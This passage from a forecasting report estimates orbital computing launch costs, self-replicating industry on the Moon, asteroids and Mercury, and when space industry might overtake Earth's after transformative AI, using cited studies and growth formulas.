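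The team's other estimate is based on the parts and fuel of a planned larger Starship rather than on past prices. It puts SpaceX's cost at about $460 per kilogram if the rocket flies once, under $60 if each component flies ten times, and under $15 if each flies a hundred times. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram, so the total can't fall below that. This estimate is better evidence that launch could become cheap, as long as Starship can fly repeatedly with little repair work.

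For orbital data centres to compete with those on the ground, satellites would have to be cheap to build as well as launch. Turyshev compares an entire satellite, apart from its chips, with the buildings, power supply and cooling that a ground data centre needs, which cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellite can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, that would leave $50 to $800 for building the satellite. The lower end is close to the price of a family car, which is around $20 per kilogram. Communications, failures and operating costs would reduce the amount available further.

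Van Berkel's estimate of the launch cost is much lower because he accepts Musk's mass estimate. He estimates that launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion, compared with $35–60 billion for a complete ground data centre of that size. With Turyshev's mass estimate, the launch would cost $8 billion.

Van Berkel still concludes that training the largest AI models in orbit is unlikely to be competitive, though running finished models may be feasible. Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of racks that constantly exchange results. In a ground data centre, layers of switches connect any rack to any other, while each satellite in a formation would link by laser only to its four or six nearest neighbours. If half of 8,000 racks sent data to the other half, at least 4,000 links would carry the traffic on the ground, compared with about 400 in a cube of satellites and about 90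 in a flat sheet. Faster lasers could make up part of the difference.

After transformative AI, most demand for computing would probably come from running trained models, because that is how AI workers would do their jobs. Satellites could do much of this computing if it didn't require exchanging too much data with the ground. Turyshev calculates that a 1-megawatt satellite with one fast laser link could move about 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour its chips use. That is plenty for long calculations but too little for work that constantly reads from databases on Earth.

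These price comparisons are more relevant to the next decade than to an industrial explosion. If robots built everything, both satellites and ground data centres would be far cheaper, and owners would care more about the energy and machinery each required. Mass per kilowatt would still matter, because it determines how much fuel and how many rockets are needed to launch the satellites.

### Plans and what exists so far

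SpaceX has the largest plans for computing in orbit. In June 2026 it unveiled a satellite factory, Gigasat, with a target of 1 GW of orbital computing a year by late 2027 (Uko 2026, *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory*). Musk said 100 GW might be possible by 2030. The table shows what SpaceX's targets would require, treating each as a yearly rate, although Musk may have meant 100 GW as a total.

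| Target | Mass per year at 100 W/kg | Flights per year at 100 W/kg | Flights per year at 50 W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW a year by late 2027 | 10,000 tonnes | 100 | 200 |
| 100 GW "possible" by 2030 | 1 million tonnes | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 TW a year, no date | 10 million tonnes | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Even the first target would require launching over four times as much mass each year as SpaceX has recently. Reaching a million tonnes a year by 2030 seems very unlikely without transformative AI, because the annual mass launched would have to double about every five and a half months for four years. That is faster than the one-year doubling time Binder estimates for a fully automated economy.

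The company's legal filings are more cautious than its chief executive's statements. Fortune reports that the prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for deploying computing satellites and said SpaceX expected Starship to begin delivering payloads in the second half of 2026. The risk section of SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the registration document for the share sale, warns that growth depends on developing Starship at scale. Reuters quoted another passage saying that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies have to list such risks, so these warnings are weak evidence of private doubts, but the dates in the filing deserve more weight than dates in interviews.

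Musk has since brought the first launch forward. On 24 August 2026 he wrote that a space version of an Nvidia server rack would launch in the last quarter of 2027, with significant scale in 2028 (insider.gr, *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*). If so, launches will probably reach 1 GW a year at least a year after the June target of late 2027, even if the factory can make satellites at that rate by then.

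Regulators are no longer the main obstacle. On 25 November the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). A week later, Nvidia presented the computer for these satellites, a redesign of its Vera Rubin system developed with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceX will install it in satellites called Starmind (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

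*SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026), from the business site EconoTimes, also reports an order for 6,000 racks. If these racks made up the planned gigawatt, each would use about 167 kilowatts. The report gives little detail, and an order is weak evidence of when anything will launch.

*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan 2026), on the investor site Live Trading News, puts the computing power of the full million-satellite constellation at 175 GW. That is under 1% of the world's current energy use, so the constellation would be a small industry compared with Earth's. If satellites weighed 2 tonnes and lasted five years, replacing them would take 400,000 tonnes a year, or about 11 Starship flights a day.

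The AI hardware flown so far is tiny. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a single Nvidia chip and later trained a small AI model on it. In late 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite with four TPUs, which together have about the computing power of one server, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off. This small first test doesn't show that large radiators won't work, but the economic case requires continuous operation.

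Starship only recently reached orbit for the first time, according to a video caption in Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. SpaceX still launches its cargo on Falcon 9, which flew 12 to 16 times a month in 2025, by van Berkel's count. SpaceX's next Starlink satellites and its computing satellites need Starship.

Meanwhile, SpaceX is building far more computing on the ground. *Elon Is Doing It Again*, a SemiAnalysis report (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), says the company plans to add about 13 GW of data centres in 2027, up from an earlier plan of 10 GW. By November 2026 it had 3.6 GW under construction, and SemiAnalysis had identified sites for over 9 GW. Some of these sites are on campuses where SpaceX builds and launches its rockets.

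The 13 GW plan is also a target, and critics had already called the earlier 10 GW plan impossible. But the company with the cheapest access to orbit intends to add at least 13 times as much computing on the ground in 2027 as it hopes to launch. It evidently expects land, permits and power to stay easier to get than launches for the next year or two.

### Launching from a much larger economy

An industrial explosion would greatly increase how much could be launched, because the economy building the rockets might use a petawatt of power. Launching a satellite that generates 100 watts per kilogram takes 6 MJ per watt. If industry on Earth spent 1% of its energy on launch fuel, it could launch satellites with about 5% of its own power capacity each year. If satellites lasted five years and 10% failed annually, keeping as much capacity in orbit as on the ground would take about 5% of Earth's energy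 for fuel.

The table shows how much capacity different launch rates could maintain, with those losses and 100 watts per kilogram.

| Launched each year | Flights per year | Capacity maintained in orbit | Average power used for launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 TW | 10,000 | 0.4 TW | 0.02 TW |
| 1 TW | 100,000 | 3.9 TW | 0.2 TW |
| 25 TW | 2.5 million | 98 TW | 5 TW |
| 250 TW | 25 million | 980 TW | 48 TW |

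Energy alone wouldn't rule out even the last row. It would take about 70,000 launches a day, within a factor of two of the number of airline flights. Burning fossil methane at that rate would release about 75 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly twice what the world now emits from fossil fuels. Making the methane from carbon dioxide in the air would avoid this but roughly double the energy needed. Noise, falling debris and water vapour in the upper atmosphere would probably cause problems long before launches reached that rate.

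Room in the best orbits is also limited. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the low dawn–dusk band to fit terawatts of computing, but not petawatts. Producing 1 PW at 25% efficiency would take 2.9 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Argentina. Most of them would have to go much higher, which takes more fuel per tonne and reduces the payload of each flight.

Building enough rockets seems less of a problem. If each one flew a hundred times, 100,000 flights a year would use up a thousand rockets a year, each with a few hundred tonnes of mostly steel. Even if each flew only ten times, the ten thousand rockets used up each year would take very little steel for a modern economy. Reusing them quickly enough is harder, because no one has yet shown that a rocket of this size can fly again without long inspections.

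A reasonable middle estimate for launched capacity is 1 TW a year at 100 watts per kilogram, some years after transformative AI. This would take little energy, but it would require satellites half as heavy as today's best for the same power and a launch industry thousands of times larger. A low estimate is 0.1 TW a year, which would fit a world where satellites stay heavy or governments restrict launches. A high estimate is 25 TW a year, which would require an economy that had already grown severalfold and made space a priority. All three estimates scale with power per kilogram, so tripling it would raise the middle estimate to 3 TW a year with the same number of launches.

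## Estimating growth from materials mined in space

Launching 1 TW of satellites a year would keep only about 4 TW in orbit, a fifth of the world's current energy use. To match an industry of 1 PW on Earth, space industry would probably have to make most of its own equipment from material mined on the Moon, the asteroids or Mercury.

How fast space industry could grow from mined materials depends on the mass of the seed, the industry's closure (the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make), its doubling time, and the transit time for shipments from Earth.

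### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. *Replicating systems concepts*, a chapter of the group's report *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), proposes an automated, remotely controlled plant that could also make many other products. The factory would grow from a seed of 100 tons (Freitas 1981) and was meant to copy itself within a year.

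*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, says the group assumed 100 tons partly because NASA could expect to launch that much, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a working seed would weigh. If full automation proved too hard, workers on Earth could control the machines by radio, or a crew could live at the factory.

The survey also shows why planners wanted a factory that copied itself. One working group set a goal of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough for 500 GW. A 100-ton factory that only made solar cells would take 6,000 years. If the factory and its copies instead each built one new factory a year, there would be 8,192 factories after 13 years, and together they could make the cells in about nine months.

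However, Metzger (2016) says in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* that the NASA design assumed only 80% closure, so every new 100-ton factory would need 20 tons of parts from Earth. Building 8,191 copies would take about 164,000 tons of imports, over 1,600 times the mass of the seed.

### The last few percent

Raising closure from 80% to 95% would be a great engineering achievement, but it would delay the problem by only two doublings. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) lists the machines for a small lunar industry: excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, 3D printers and three assembly robots. One set weighs 7.7 tonnes, including about 390 kilograms (5%) of electronics.

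If industry on the Moon could make everything except electronics, closure would be 95% and growth would require the imports in the third column. The other columns show how higher closure would reduce those imports.

| Doublings from one set | Mass of the industry, tonnes | Imports at 95% closure, tonnes | Imports at 99%, tonnes | Imports at 99.99%, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,900 | 390 | 79 | 0.8 |
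| 20 | 8.1 million | 400,000 | 81,000 | 810 |
| 30 | 8.3 billion | 410 million | 83 million | 830,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the imported share allows 3.3 more doublings before shipments are as large again.

Launch capacity limits these imports. Landing a kilogram near the Moon's poles takes about four kilograms in low Earth orbit, so launching 10 million tonnes a year, the middle estimate for launches from Earth, would be enough to land 2.5 million tonnes. At 99% closure, the lunar industry could then add at most 250 million tonnes a year, however quickly its factories could copy themselves, so its growth would stop being exponential.

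An industry using 1 PW would need far more than that. The 7.7-tonne set uses 64 kilowatts, or about 8 watts per kilogram, because mining and refining machines weigh much more per watt than satellites. At that ratio, the industry would weigh about 120 billion tonnes. With 99% closure, it would have to import 1.2 billion tonnes, which would take almost 500 years of launches, compared with about five years at 99.99% closure.

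Chips are likely to be the last parts made in space. They weigh little, but making them requires lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), very pure chemicals and dust-free rooms. The NASA group concluded that near-complete closure would be far easier than full closure, because chip-making equipment would be heavy to launch and would take up much of the factory's capacity.

### Starting with crude machines

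Metzger and colleagues propose starting with a seed that can't copy itself. The first machines from Earth would build a cruder second generation, equivalent to 1700s technology, and each later generation would be more advanced. Their model has six generations, spaced two years apart.

Workers on Earth operate the first generation of machines by remote control. These machines build a second generation from poor-quality alloys. The second generation weighs 2.5 times as much as the first and uses electronics shipped from Earth. The third makes circuit boards but imports the chips. The fourth builds lithography machines around imported chips. By the fifth, all chips come from the Moon, and the sixth makes everything.

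In the faster of two cases, 41 tonnes landed on the Moon grow into 40,000 tonnes of machinery, with as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. If the machines run at half speed, only 12 tonnes have to land, but they grow into 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. In a follow-up paper, Metzger describes the faster case as 42 tonnes growing to 100,000 tonnes, without explaining the change.

Small changes in the inputs have large effects because they compound over the generations. Near the poles, panels that follow the Sun could power the industry about 70% of the time. Closer to the equator, where nights last two weeks, they could power it 40% of the time, and the final industry would be more than ten times smaller. If the robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the project would need either twice as much landed mass, 83 tonnes, or another six to eight years.

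Growth depends most on printing speed. The faster case assumes that each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms at the time of the modelling. At that speed, a generation might take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in iron or aluminium, which should reach a kilogram an hour.

The model is a useful check on seed mass, but it provides little evidence about whether full closure is possible. The shares of electronics made on the Moon (90% in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and 100%) are targets the team put into the spreadsheet. Nobody has listed the parts of a lunar lithography machine and shown that the previous generation could make them. Metzger also concedes that the model may be far too simple if machines break down and nobody is there to repair them, and recommends building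 the industry beside a crewed outpost.

His cost estimate is crude as well. The International Space Station cost about $360 million a tonne. At that rate, 12 to 42 tonnes on the Moon would cost $17 billion to $60 billion, not including the outpost. He expects machines to be much cheaper if they don't have to keep people alive.

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, is more doubtful about automation. He proposes a factory that makes almost all of its own parts, imports its most complicated machinery and never runs by itself. Tens of thousands of computers on Earth would control a factory on the Moon, while astronauts would run those on Mercury, Mars or the asteroids. The number of astronauts would grow almost as fast as the factory.

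Shubov expects it to take about ten years to set up such a factory beyond the Moon. After 10 to 12 doublings, it would weigh several million tonnes and generate 20 to 50 GW. Another 15 to 18 doublings would bring it to about a trillion tonnes and 5 to 10 PW. He doesn't derive a doubling time, but he says that doubling in less than a year would produce a large colony within two decades.

He does give a useful measure of machine speed, the time a machine takes to make its own mass in product. A 25-tonne machine that makes steel pipe takes two days, and some machines that make nuts take almost a month. Since a part has to pass through several machines, he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole process. A 300-kilogram printer running at half a kilogram an hour, 70% of the time, takes 36 days. The whole 7.7-tonne set of equipment takes about 115 days, because it also includes the machines that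 dig, refine and generate power. Conventional machine tools could therefore speed up lunar industry, but they would mainly remove one of several limits.

Once the industry no longer needs Earth, Metzger and colleagues expect it to triple every year, doubling about every seven and a half months. At that rate, it would grow from 32 megawatts in their fifth generation to 1 petawatt in about 16 years.

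### Taking Mercury apart

The largest of these plans would surround the Sun with solar collectors made from Mercury. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly a civilisation could do this. The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which power equipment that mines rock, processes it and launches it into space. The material becomes collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

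Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes to lifting material, which takes 9 MJ per kilogram. They also assume that half of the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years.

A square kilometre near Mercury receives 9.2 GW of sunlight and delivers 3.1 GW. A tenth of that lifts 34 kilograms a second, or about 1.1 million tonnes a year, and half of this mass makes 136 square kilometres of collectors. Each collector thus pays for 136 more every year, but only after a five-year wait, so the annual growth rate g satisfies:

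g = 136 × e^(−5g)

The solution is a growth rate of 0.99 per year, or a doubling time of a little over eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. On these assumptions, the collectors would deliver 1 PW after 15 or 16 years. If processing took six months instead of five years, the doubling time would fall to about six weeks.

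These results treat energy as the only limit on growth, but mining also requires machinery. A square kilometre of panels can power a mine that moves a million tonnes a year. Moving that much would take about 6,000 sets of Metzger and colleagues' machines, weighing 47,000 tonnes in total, or 12 times as much as the panels. If every new square kilometre of panels needed that much machinery too, the formula would give a doubling time of about 14 months.

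The total number of doublings is easier to estimate. Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10²⁰ tonnes, so a seed of a million tonnes would need 48 doublings to reach that mass. That would take 48 years at one doubling a year, or four years at one a month. Overtaking industry on Earth would take far fewer doublings. At 8 watts per kilogram, the seed would use about 8 GW, and would reach 1 PW after 17 doublings.

Heat would slow the later doublings. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, calculates that if all the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Even if half the power went into lifting rock, disassembling the planet would take about 850 years if the surface were kept below 2,000 K, roughly where rock melts. At 4,000 K, the highest melting point of any known material, it would still take over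 50 years.

The objection holds for plans to use the whole planet, but it barely affects the comparison with Earth. Mercury already intercepts about 170 PW of sunlight, nearly as much as Earth does. An industry using 1 PW would add less than 1% to that, and could run on surface panels without launching collectors.

### What better robots would change

All four studies depend on robots, but they differ on how capable those robots will be. The NASA group hoped for a fully automated factory and kept human control as a fallback. Metzger and colleagues rely on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which robots learn like mice by 2030, plan like monkeys by 2040 and reason like humans by 2050. They need only the mouse stage to finish their lunar industry. Shubov thinks people will have to guide the factories until the very distant future. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do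 any task people can, though they have the next few millennia in mind.

Transformative AI would remove most of these differences. Robots could assemble and repair machines without operators on Earth, and nobody would need to grow food for astronauts. AI would also speed up design. Shubov thinks that designing just the system for shaping and assembling parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. A million AI workers, each as productive as one expert, would do 300,000 expert-years of work in under four months.

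Transformative AI wouldn't change the strength of sunlight, the length of the lunar night or shipping times. Tests would still take time, because drills, bearings and seals fail in ways that designers learn about only by running them in vacuum and dust.

Closure is also harder if the robots need to think as well as human workers. If that takes about a thousand trillion operations a second, as Binder estimates, every new group of robots needs some of the most advanced chips made. Metzger and colleagues planned for much simpler chips. Data centres on Earth could control robots on the Moon, because a radio signal takes only about two and a half seconds to make the round trip. The round trip to Mercury takes 10 to 23 minutes, so robots there would need chips on site.

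### The Moon, the asteroids and Mercury

The best place to start depends on which imports the industry still needs.

| | Moon | Main asteroid belt | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit on a low-energy path | about 3 days | about 15 months | about 3.5 months |
| Sunlight compared with Earth's orbit | the same, with two-week nights except near the poles | about one-seventh | nearly seven times as strong, with nights of almost three months |
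| Useful materials | aluminium, iron, silicon, some polar ice | nickel-iron, carbon, water | magnesium, aluminium, sodium, graphite, some polar ice |
| Main shortages | carbon, nitrogen, copper, sodium, chlorine | sunlight | iron near the surface |

**The Moon** is by far the easiest source to reach. But Ellery, a space engineer who works on self-replicating machines, lists many shortages there in his slides *My Dastardly Plan to Colonise the Universe*. Lunar soil contains about 124 parts per million of carbon, so extracting a tonne of carbon requires processing at least 8,000 tonnes of soil. The Moon has too little carbon for most plastics and too little zinc, tin and lead for most solders.

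Ellery proposes designing around the shortages. Aluminium can replace copper in wiring, and silicones can replace some plastics. He thinks ten basic materials could supply every part of a robotic spacecraft, with salt imported from Earth and recycled in the process. Instead of chips, his spacecraft would use vacuum tubes, the glass valves found in early computers. Vacuum tubes might work for controlling motors, but no practical number of them could run an AI that did the work of a person.

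Metzger and colleagues are more optimistic, saying that the Moon has every element a healthy industry needs. Its polar ice contains carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. But estimates cited by Shubov put the ice at 430 to 660 million tonnes, well under 1% of the mass of a 120-billion-tonne industry. The ice could support the early doublings if factories recycled these elements, but later doublings would need another source or machines that used hardly any of them.

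**Asteroids** have the carbon and water that the Moon lacks. The main belt holds about 3 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of material, including nickel-rich metal that needs little refining, and an asteroid's weak gravity makes it easy to launch from. But solar collectors there would need seven times the area to produce the same power as near Earth, so Shubov would use nuclear reactors on some asteroids. Some asteroids pass much closer to Earth, but they are small and often inconvenient to reach.

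**Mercury** has the strongest sunlight, and by Shubov's account its soil contains 1% to 3% graphite, about a hundred times the carbon in lunar soil. An industry that already had full closure would probably grow fastest there. Getting equipment there is harder. A direct trip takes about three and a half months, and the planets line up for one only every 116 days. NASA's MESSENGER probe took over six years to enter orbit because it swung past planets on the way to save fuel.

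### Why distance limits the doubling time

Parts for a growing industry have to leave Earth before the industry is large enough to use them. If it doubles during the trip, the shipment has to be twice as large as the industry's needs on the day of launch. At a steady growth rate, the imports in transit, compared with the mass of the industry, come to:

(1 − closure) × (2^(transit time / doubling time) − 1)

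The table gives the result at 99% closure.

| Doubling time | Moon, 3 days | Mercury, 105 days | Main belt, 470 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.2% | 180% | 130 million times |
| 1 month | 0.07% | 10% | 520 times |
| 6 months | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 0.006% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

If an industry on Mercury doubled every two weeks and imported 1% of its parts from Earth, the shipments in transit would have nearly twice the industry's own mass. Raising closure, the share of parts made locally, from 99% to 99.99% would cut the shipments in transit to 1.8% of its mass. Industry on Mercury could therefore double in weeks only once closure was nearly complete. In the asteroid belt, even doubling monthly would in practice require complete closure. Launch capacity would still limit growth on the Moon, but distance would hardly matter.

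Sending the chips ahead of time doesn't avoid this. Ten doublings at 99% closure require imports weighing ten times as much as the original seed, and rockets would have to deliver all of them at the start. Planners would also have to know years ahead which parts will break.

The natural order is to start on the Moon, learn to make chips there, and then send a complete seed to Mercury or the asteroids. Shubov also expects colonisation to begin on the Moon, partly so that lunar ice can supply rocket fuel for trips further out. Metzger and colleagues would send a first fleet carrying 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt.

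### Satellite factories on the Moon

In 2026, Musk and SpaceX proposed factories on the Moon that would build computing satellites from lunar material. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track several kilometres long, would launch the satellites into space without rockets. The target is over 1 PW of satellites a year, more than a thousand times the 1 TW a year that Musk thinks rockets could launch from Earth. Nobody has built any of the hardware, and no factory has ever made anything from lunar soil on the Moon.

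Leaving the Moon takes about 2.8 MJ per kilogram, compared with 600 MJ for a Starship launch from Earth. A satellite producing 100 watts per kilogram would generate its launch energy in about eight hours if launched from the Moon by a perfectly efficient mass driver, compared with 69 days if launched from Earth on Starship.

The difficulty is scale. At 100 watts per kilogram, 1 PW of satellites would weigh 10 billion tonnes, about five times the world's annual steel production. Designers in the 1970s planned a lunar mass driver that would launch 30,000 tonnes a year at first and 600,000 later. Musk's target would require launching 10 billion tonnes a year, which would take more than 16,000 such drivers at the higher rate.

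Metzger and colleagues' machines use 58 MJ per kilogram of parts. Making 10 billion tonnes a year at that rate would take about 18 TW, nearly as much power as humanity now uses. Launching the parts would take only another terawatt or two. A lunar industry of 1 GW would need 14 doublings to reach that size, so the target describes what a mature industry might do, not how soon it could exist.

A smaller version looks much more plausible. Solar arrays and radiators make up most of a satellite's mass. Factories on the Moon could make both largely from aluminium, silicon and glass, while chips would come from Earth. If imports made up 2% of each satellite's mass, the 2.5 million tonnes a year that rockets could land on the Moon would be enough for 125 million tonnes of satellites, or 12.5 TW a year. That is over ten times what the same rockets could launch as complete satellites.

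### Objections to industry in space

**Space is a hard place to build.** The physicist Tom Murphy, who writes the blog *Do the Math*, has long argued that space offers no escape from the limits to growth on Earth. Space is much farther away and more hostile than most people imagine, and every trip takes a lot of energy. The sea floor and Antarctica are easier places to live than the Moon, and almost nobody lives there.

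Most of this argument is about people, but robots need no air, food or return trip, and satellites already work for years in a vacuum. The comparison with Antarctica still applies to factories, though. Firms don't build smelters there, because building elsewhere is cheaper. Unless a government paid for it, owners would probably have little commercial reason to build on the Moon until land, heat or politics made growth on Earth expensive.

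Murphy also points out that growth can't continue for long even in space. At 2.3% a year, energy use would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,300 years. This limit doesn't affect whether space industry could overtake Earth's, because that would take about 20 of the 44 possible doublings.

**Nobody has built a factory that copies itself.** Shubov stresses this, and thinks a fully automatic one might take the work of trillions of experts. Supporters point to factories that already run almost without people. Metzger describes one in Japan where robots build about 50 robots a day and can work unsupervised for up to 30 days. But that factory gets finished motors, steel and chips from thousands of suppliers, so its robots do only the final assembly.

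A related objection is that modern industry may not work on a small scale. Earth's economy as a whole makes everything it needs, but no single country does, and making the best chips depends on specialised suppliers across several continents. Metzger and colleagues reply that space industry could make simpler chips at first and improve them later. This works for machines that need little computing, but an industry run by AI would need good chips early, at least beyond the Moon. More AI researchers could design a compact chip factory, but until someone builds one on Earth, we can only guess its minimum mass.

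**Earlier forecasts were wrong.** In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed space colonies of 10,000 people who would build solar power stations. Senator William Proxmire, who controlled NASA's funding in the Senate, called the idea a "nutty fantasy". The colonies were never built because launch stayed expensive and the work needed people. Transformative AI would solve the labour problem and cheaper rockets might solve the launch problem, so the failure is little evidence about the prospects of a robotic industry. It is better evidence that space enthusiasts tend to set optimistic schedules.

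### Choosing a doubling time and a delay

A convenient size for a seed is still 1 GW. At 8 watts per kilogram, it would weigh about 120,000 tonnes. Under the middle launch estimate, delivering it to the Moon would take about two and a half weeks, but designing and testing it would take much longer.

A year is a reasonable middle estimate for the doubling time in space. This is slower than the seven and a half months that Metzger and colleagues assume, because their figure leaves out most breakdowns and delays. It is close to the 14 months for Mercury once the machinery is included. A fast estimate would be three months, which would require machine tools instead of printers and full closure, meaning that the industry makes all its own parts. Three years would be slow but quite possible if chips remained scarce or the lunar night kept stopping work.

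The development delay is harder to estimate. Metzger and colleagues' six generations take about 12 years, and Shubov allows ten years for setting up a factory beyond the Moon. AI could shorten both, mainly by doing design work in parallel and testing machines in vacuum chambers on Earth first. Five years from transformative AI to a working 1 GW seed seems a reasonable middle estimate, with two years as a fast case and 15 as a slow one. All three estimates assume that the seed reaches at least 99.99% closure soon after it starts to grow, or that launches from Earth expand enough to supply what it can't make.

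## Calculating when space would overtake Earth

This section uses two formulas to calculate a crossover date from the earlier estimates of growth, limits, launch and lunar industry. The formulas and dates are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts, and all dates are measured from the arrival of transformative AI.

### The formulas

Industry on Earth starts at 20 TW, doubles every Te years and stops growing at the ceiling K. Industry in space starts d years after transformative AI with a seed of capacity S₀, and doubles every Ts years. After t years:

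Earth = 20 TW × 2^(t/Te), up to K

space = S₀ × 2^((t − d)/Ts), from year d onwards

If space industry doubles no faster than industry on Earth, it can catch up only after Earth has stopped, when the target stays fixed at K:

crossover = d + Ts × log₂(K/S₀)

The middle estimates so far are a delay of five years, a seed of 1 GW, a space doubling time of one year and a ceiling of 1 PW. Going from 1 GW to 1 PW takes 19.9 doublings, so crossover comes in year 24.9.

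Earth's doubling time doesn't appear in this formula. Earth has almost 25 years to reach 1 PW, and any doubling time under about 4.4 years gets it there in time. The slow start on Earth could delay 1 PW until year 11 or 15, but that wouldn't change when space overtakes Earth.

If space industry doubles faster than industry on Earth, it may catch up while Earth is still growing. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives:

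log₂(S₀) + (t − d)/Ts = log₂(20 TW) + t/Te

Collecting the terms in t gives:

crossover = (d/Ts + log₂(20 TW/S₀)) / (1/Ts − 1/Te)

The top of the fraction is how many doublings space starts behind Earth, including those it misses during the delay. The bottom is how many doublings space gains on Earth each year.

Suppose Earth doubles every three years and space every six months, again with a 1 GW seed after five years. Space starts 10 + 14.3 = 24.3 doublings behind and gains 1.67 a year, so it catches up in year 14.6, when each has about 580 TW. The first formula gives year 15.0 for the same inputs, five months later, because Earth is already within a doubling of its ceiling by then. When Ts is shorter than Te, the earlier of the two dates is correct.

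### Three takeoff speeds

Suppose that industry on Earth grows to 6 PW, the output of solar panels on all land, and that space industry has reached 1% of that, 60 TW, when Earth stops growing. Earth needs 8.2 doublings to get from 20 TW to 6 PW, and space then needs another 6.6 to grow a hundredfold, for a total of 14.9. If Earth and space have the same doubling time, crossover takes about 30 years at two years per doubling, 15 years at one year, and 15 months at one month.

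The table shows the number of years from transformative AI to crossover for this case and for a 1 GW seed that starts in year two, the fast estimate for the development delay. It also shows both cases with a political cap of 100 TW, under which a 1% seed is 1 TW.

| Doubling time on Earth and in space | 6 PW ceiling, 60 TW seed when Earth stops | 6 PW ceiling, 1 GW seed in year two | 100 TW cap, 1 TW seed when Earth stops | 100 TW cap, 1 GW seed in year two |
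|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 29.7 | 47.0 | 17.9 | 35.2 |
| One year | 14.9 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
| One month | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

With monthly doubling, the first column is hard to believe. Earth would reach its 6 PW ceiling about eight months after transformative AI, and 60 TW of equipment would have to be working in space by then. If developing that equipment took five years, crossover would come in year 5.6, and nearly all of the wait would be development. With a two-year doubling time, Earth would take over 16 years to reach its ceiling, which leaves plenty of time to develop a seed but not necessarily to build a 60 TW one.

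### Could anyone deliver a 60 TW seed?

A seed of 60 TW is three times the world's current energy use. Built from satellites that produce 100 watts per kilogram, it would weigh 600 million tonnes and take 6 million Starship flights to launch. At the middle estimate of 1 TW launched a year, the total in orbit would level off at about 3.9 TW and never reach 60 TW. At the high estimate of 25 TW a year, it would reach 60 TW in about 2.7 years.

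However, those satellites couldn't mine or make anything. At the 8 watts per kilogram of Metzger and colleagues' lunar machines, 60 TW of equipment would weigh 7.5 billion tonnes. Landing it on the Moon would require lifting four times that mass to low Earth orbit, which would take 300 million flights, or more than 800,000 a day for a year. The fuel would take only about five weeks of a 6 PW Earth's energy output, but it's hard to imagine enough launch sites for that many flights.

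Growing the 1% seed in space doesn't solve the problem either, because going from 1 GW to 60 TW takes 15.9 doublings, almost twice as many as Earth needs to reach 6 PW. If both doubled yearly, space industry would have to start growing more than seven years before transformative AI arrived. A 1% seed is plausible only if space industry doubles about twice as fast as Earth's, or if Earth stays at its ceiling for years before the calculation starts counting space's growth. The 1 GW columns are therefore a better guide.

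A political cap makes the 1% seed only slightly easier to deliver. A 1 TW seed would take a year of launches at the middle rate if it consisted of satellites, and would still take 5 million flights if it consisted of lunar machinery.

### Steady deliveries

The formulas assume a single delivery, but rockets would presumably keep flying after the first seed landed. At the middle launch rate, they could land 2.5 million tonnes a year on the Moon, which at 8 watts per kilogram is 20 GW of new machinery annually. If F is the capacity delivered each year, growth follows:

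dS/dt = (ln 2/Ts) × S + F

The solution soon becomes indistinguishable from growth that began with a larger seed:

effective seed = S₀ + F × Ts/ln 2

If capacity doubles yearly, deliveries of 20 GW a year have the same effect as adding 29 GW to the initial 1 GW seed, for an effective seed of 30 GW. This saves 4.9 doublings, so crossover in the middle case moves from year 24.9 to about year 20. At the high launch rate, deliveries of 500 GW a year would bring it forward to about year 15.

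Early deliveries matter much more than late ones, because a machine that lands a year later misses a doubling and so contributes half as much by the crossover date. Deliveries in the tenth year contribute almost nothing to growth, unless they are chips or other parts that the lunar industry can't make.

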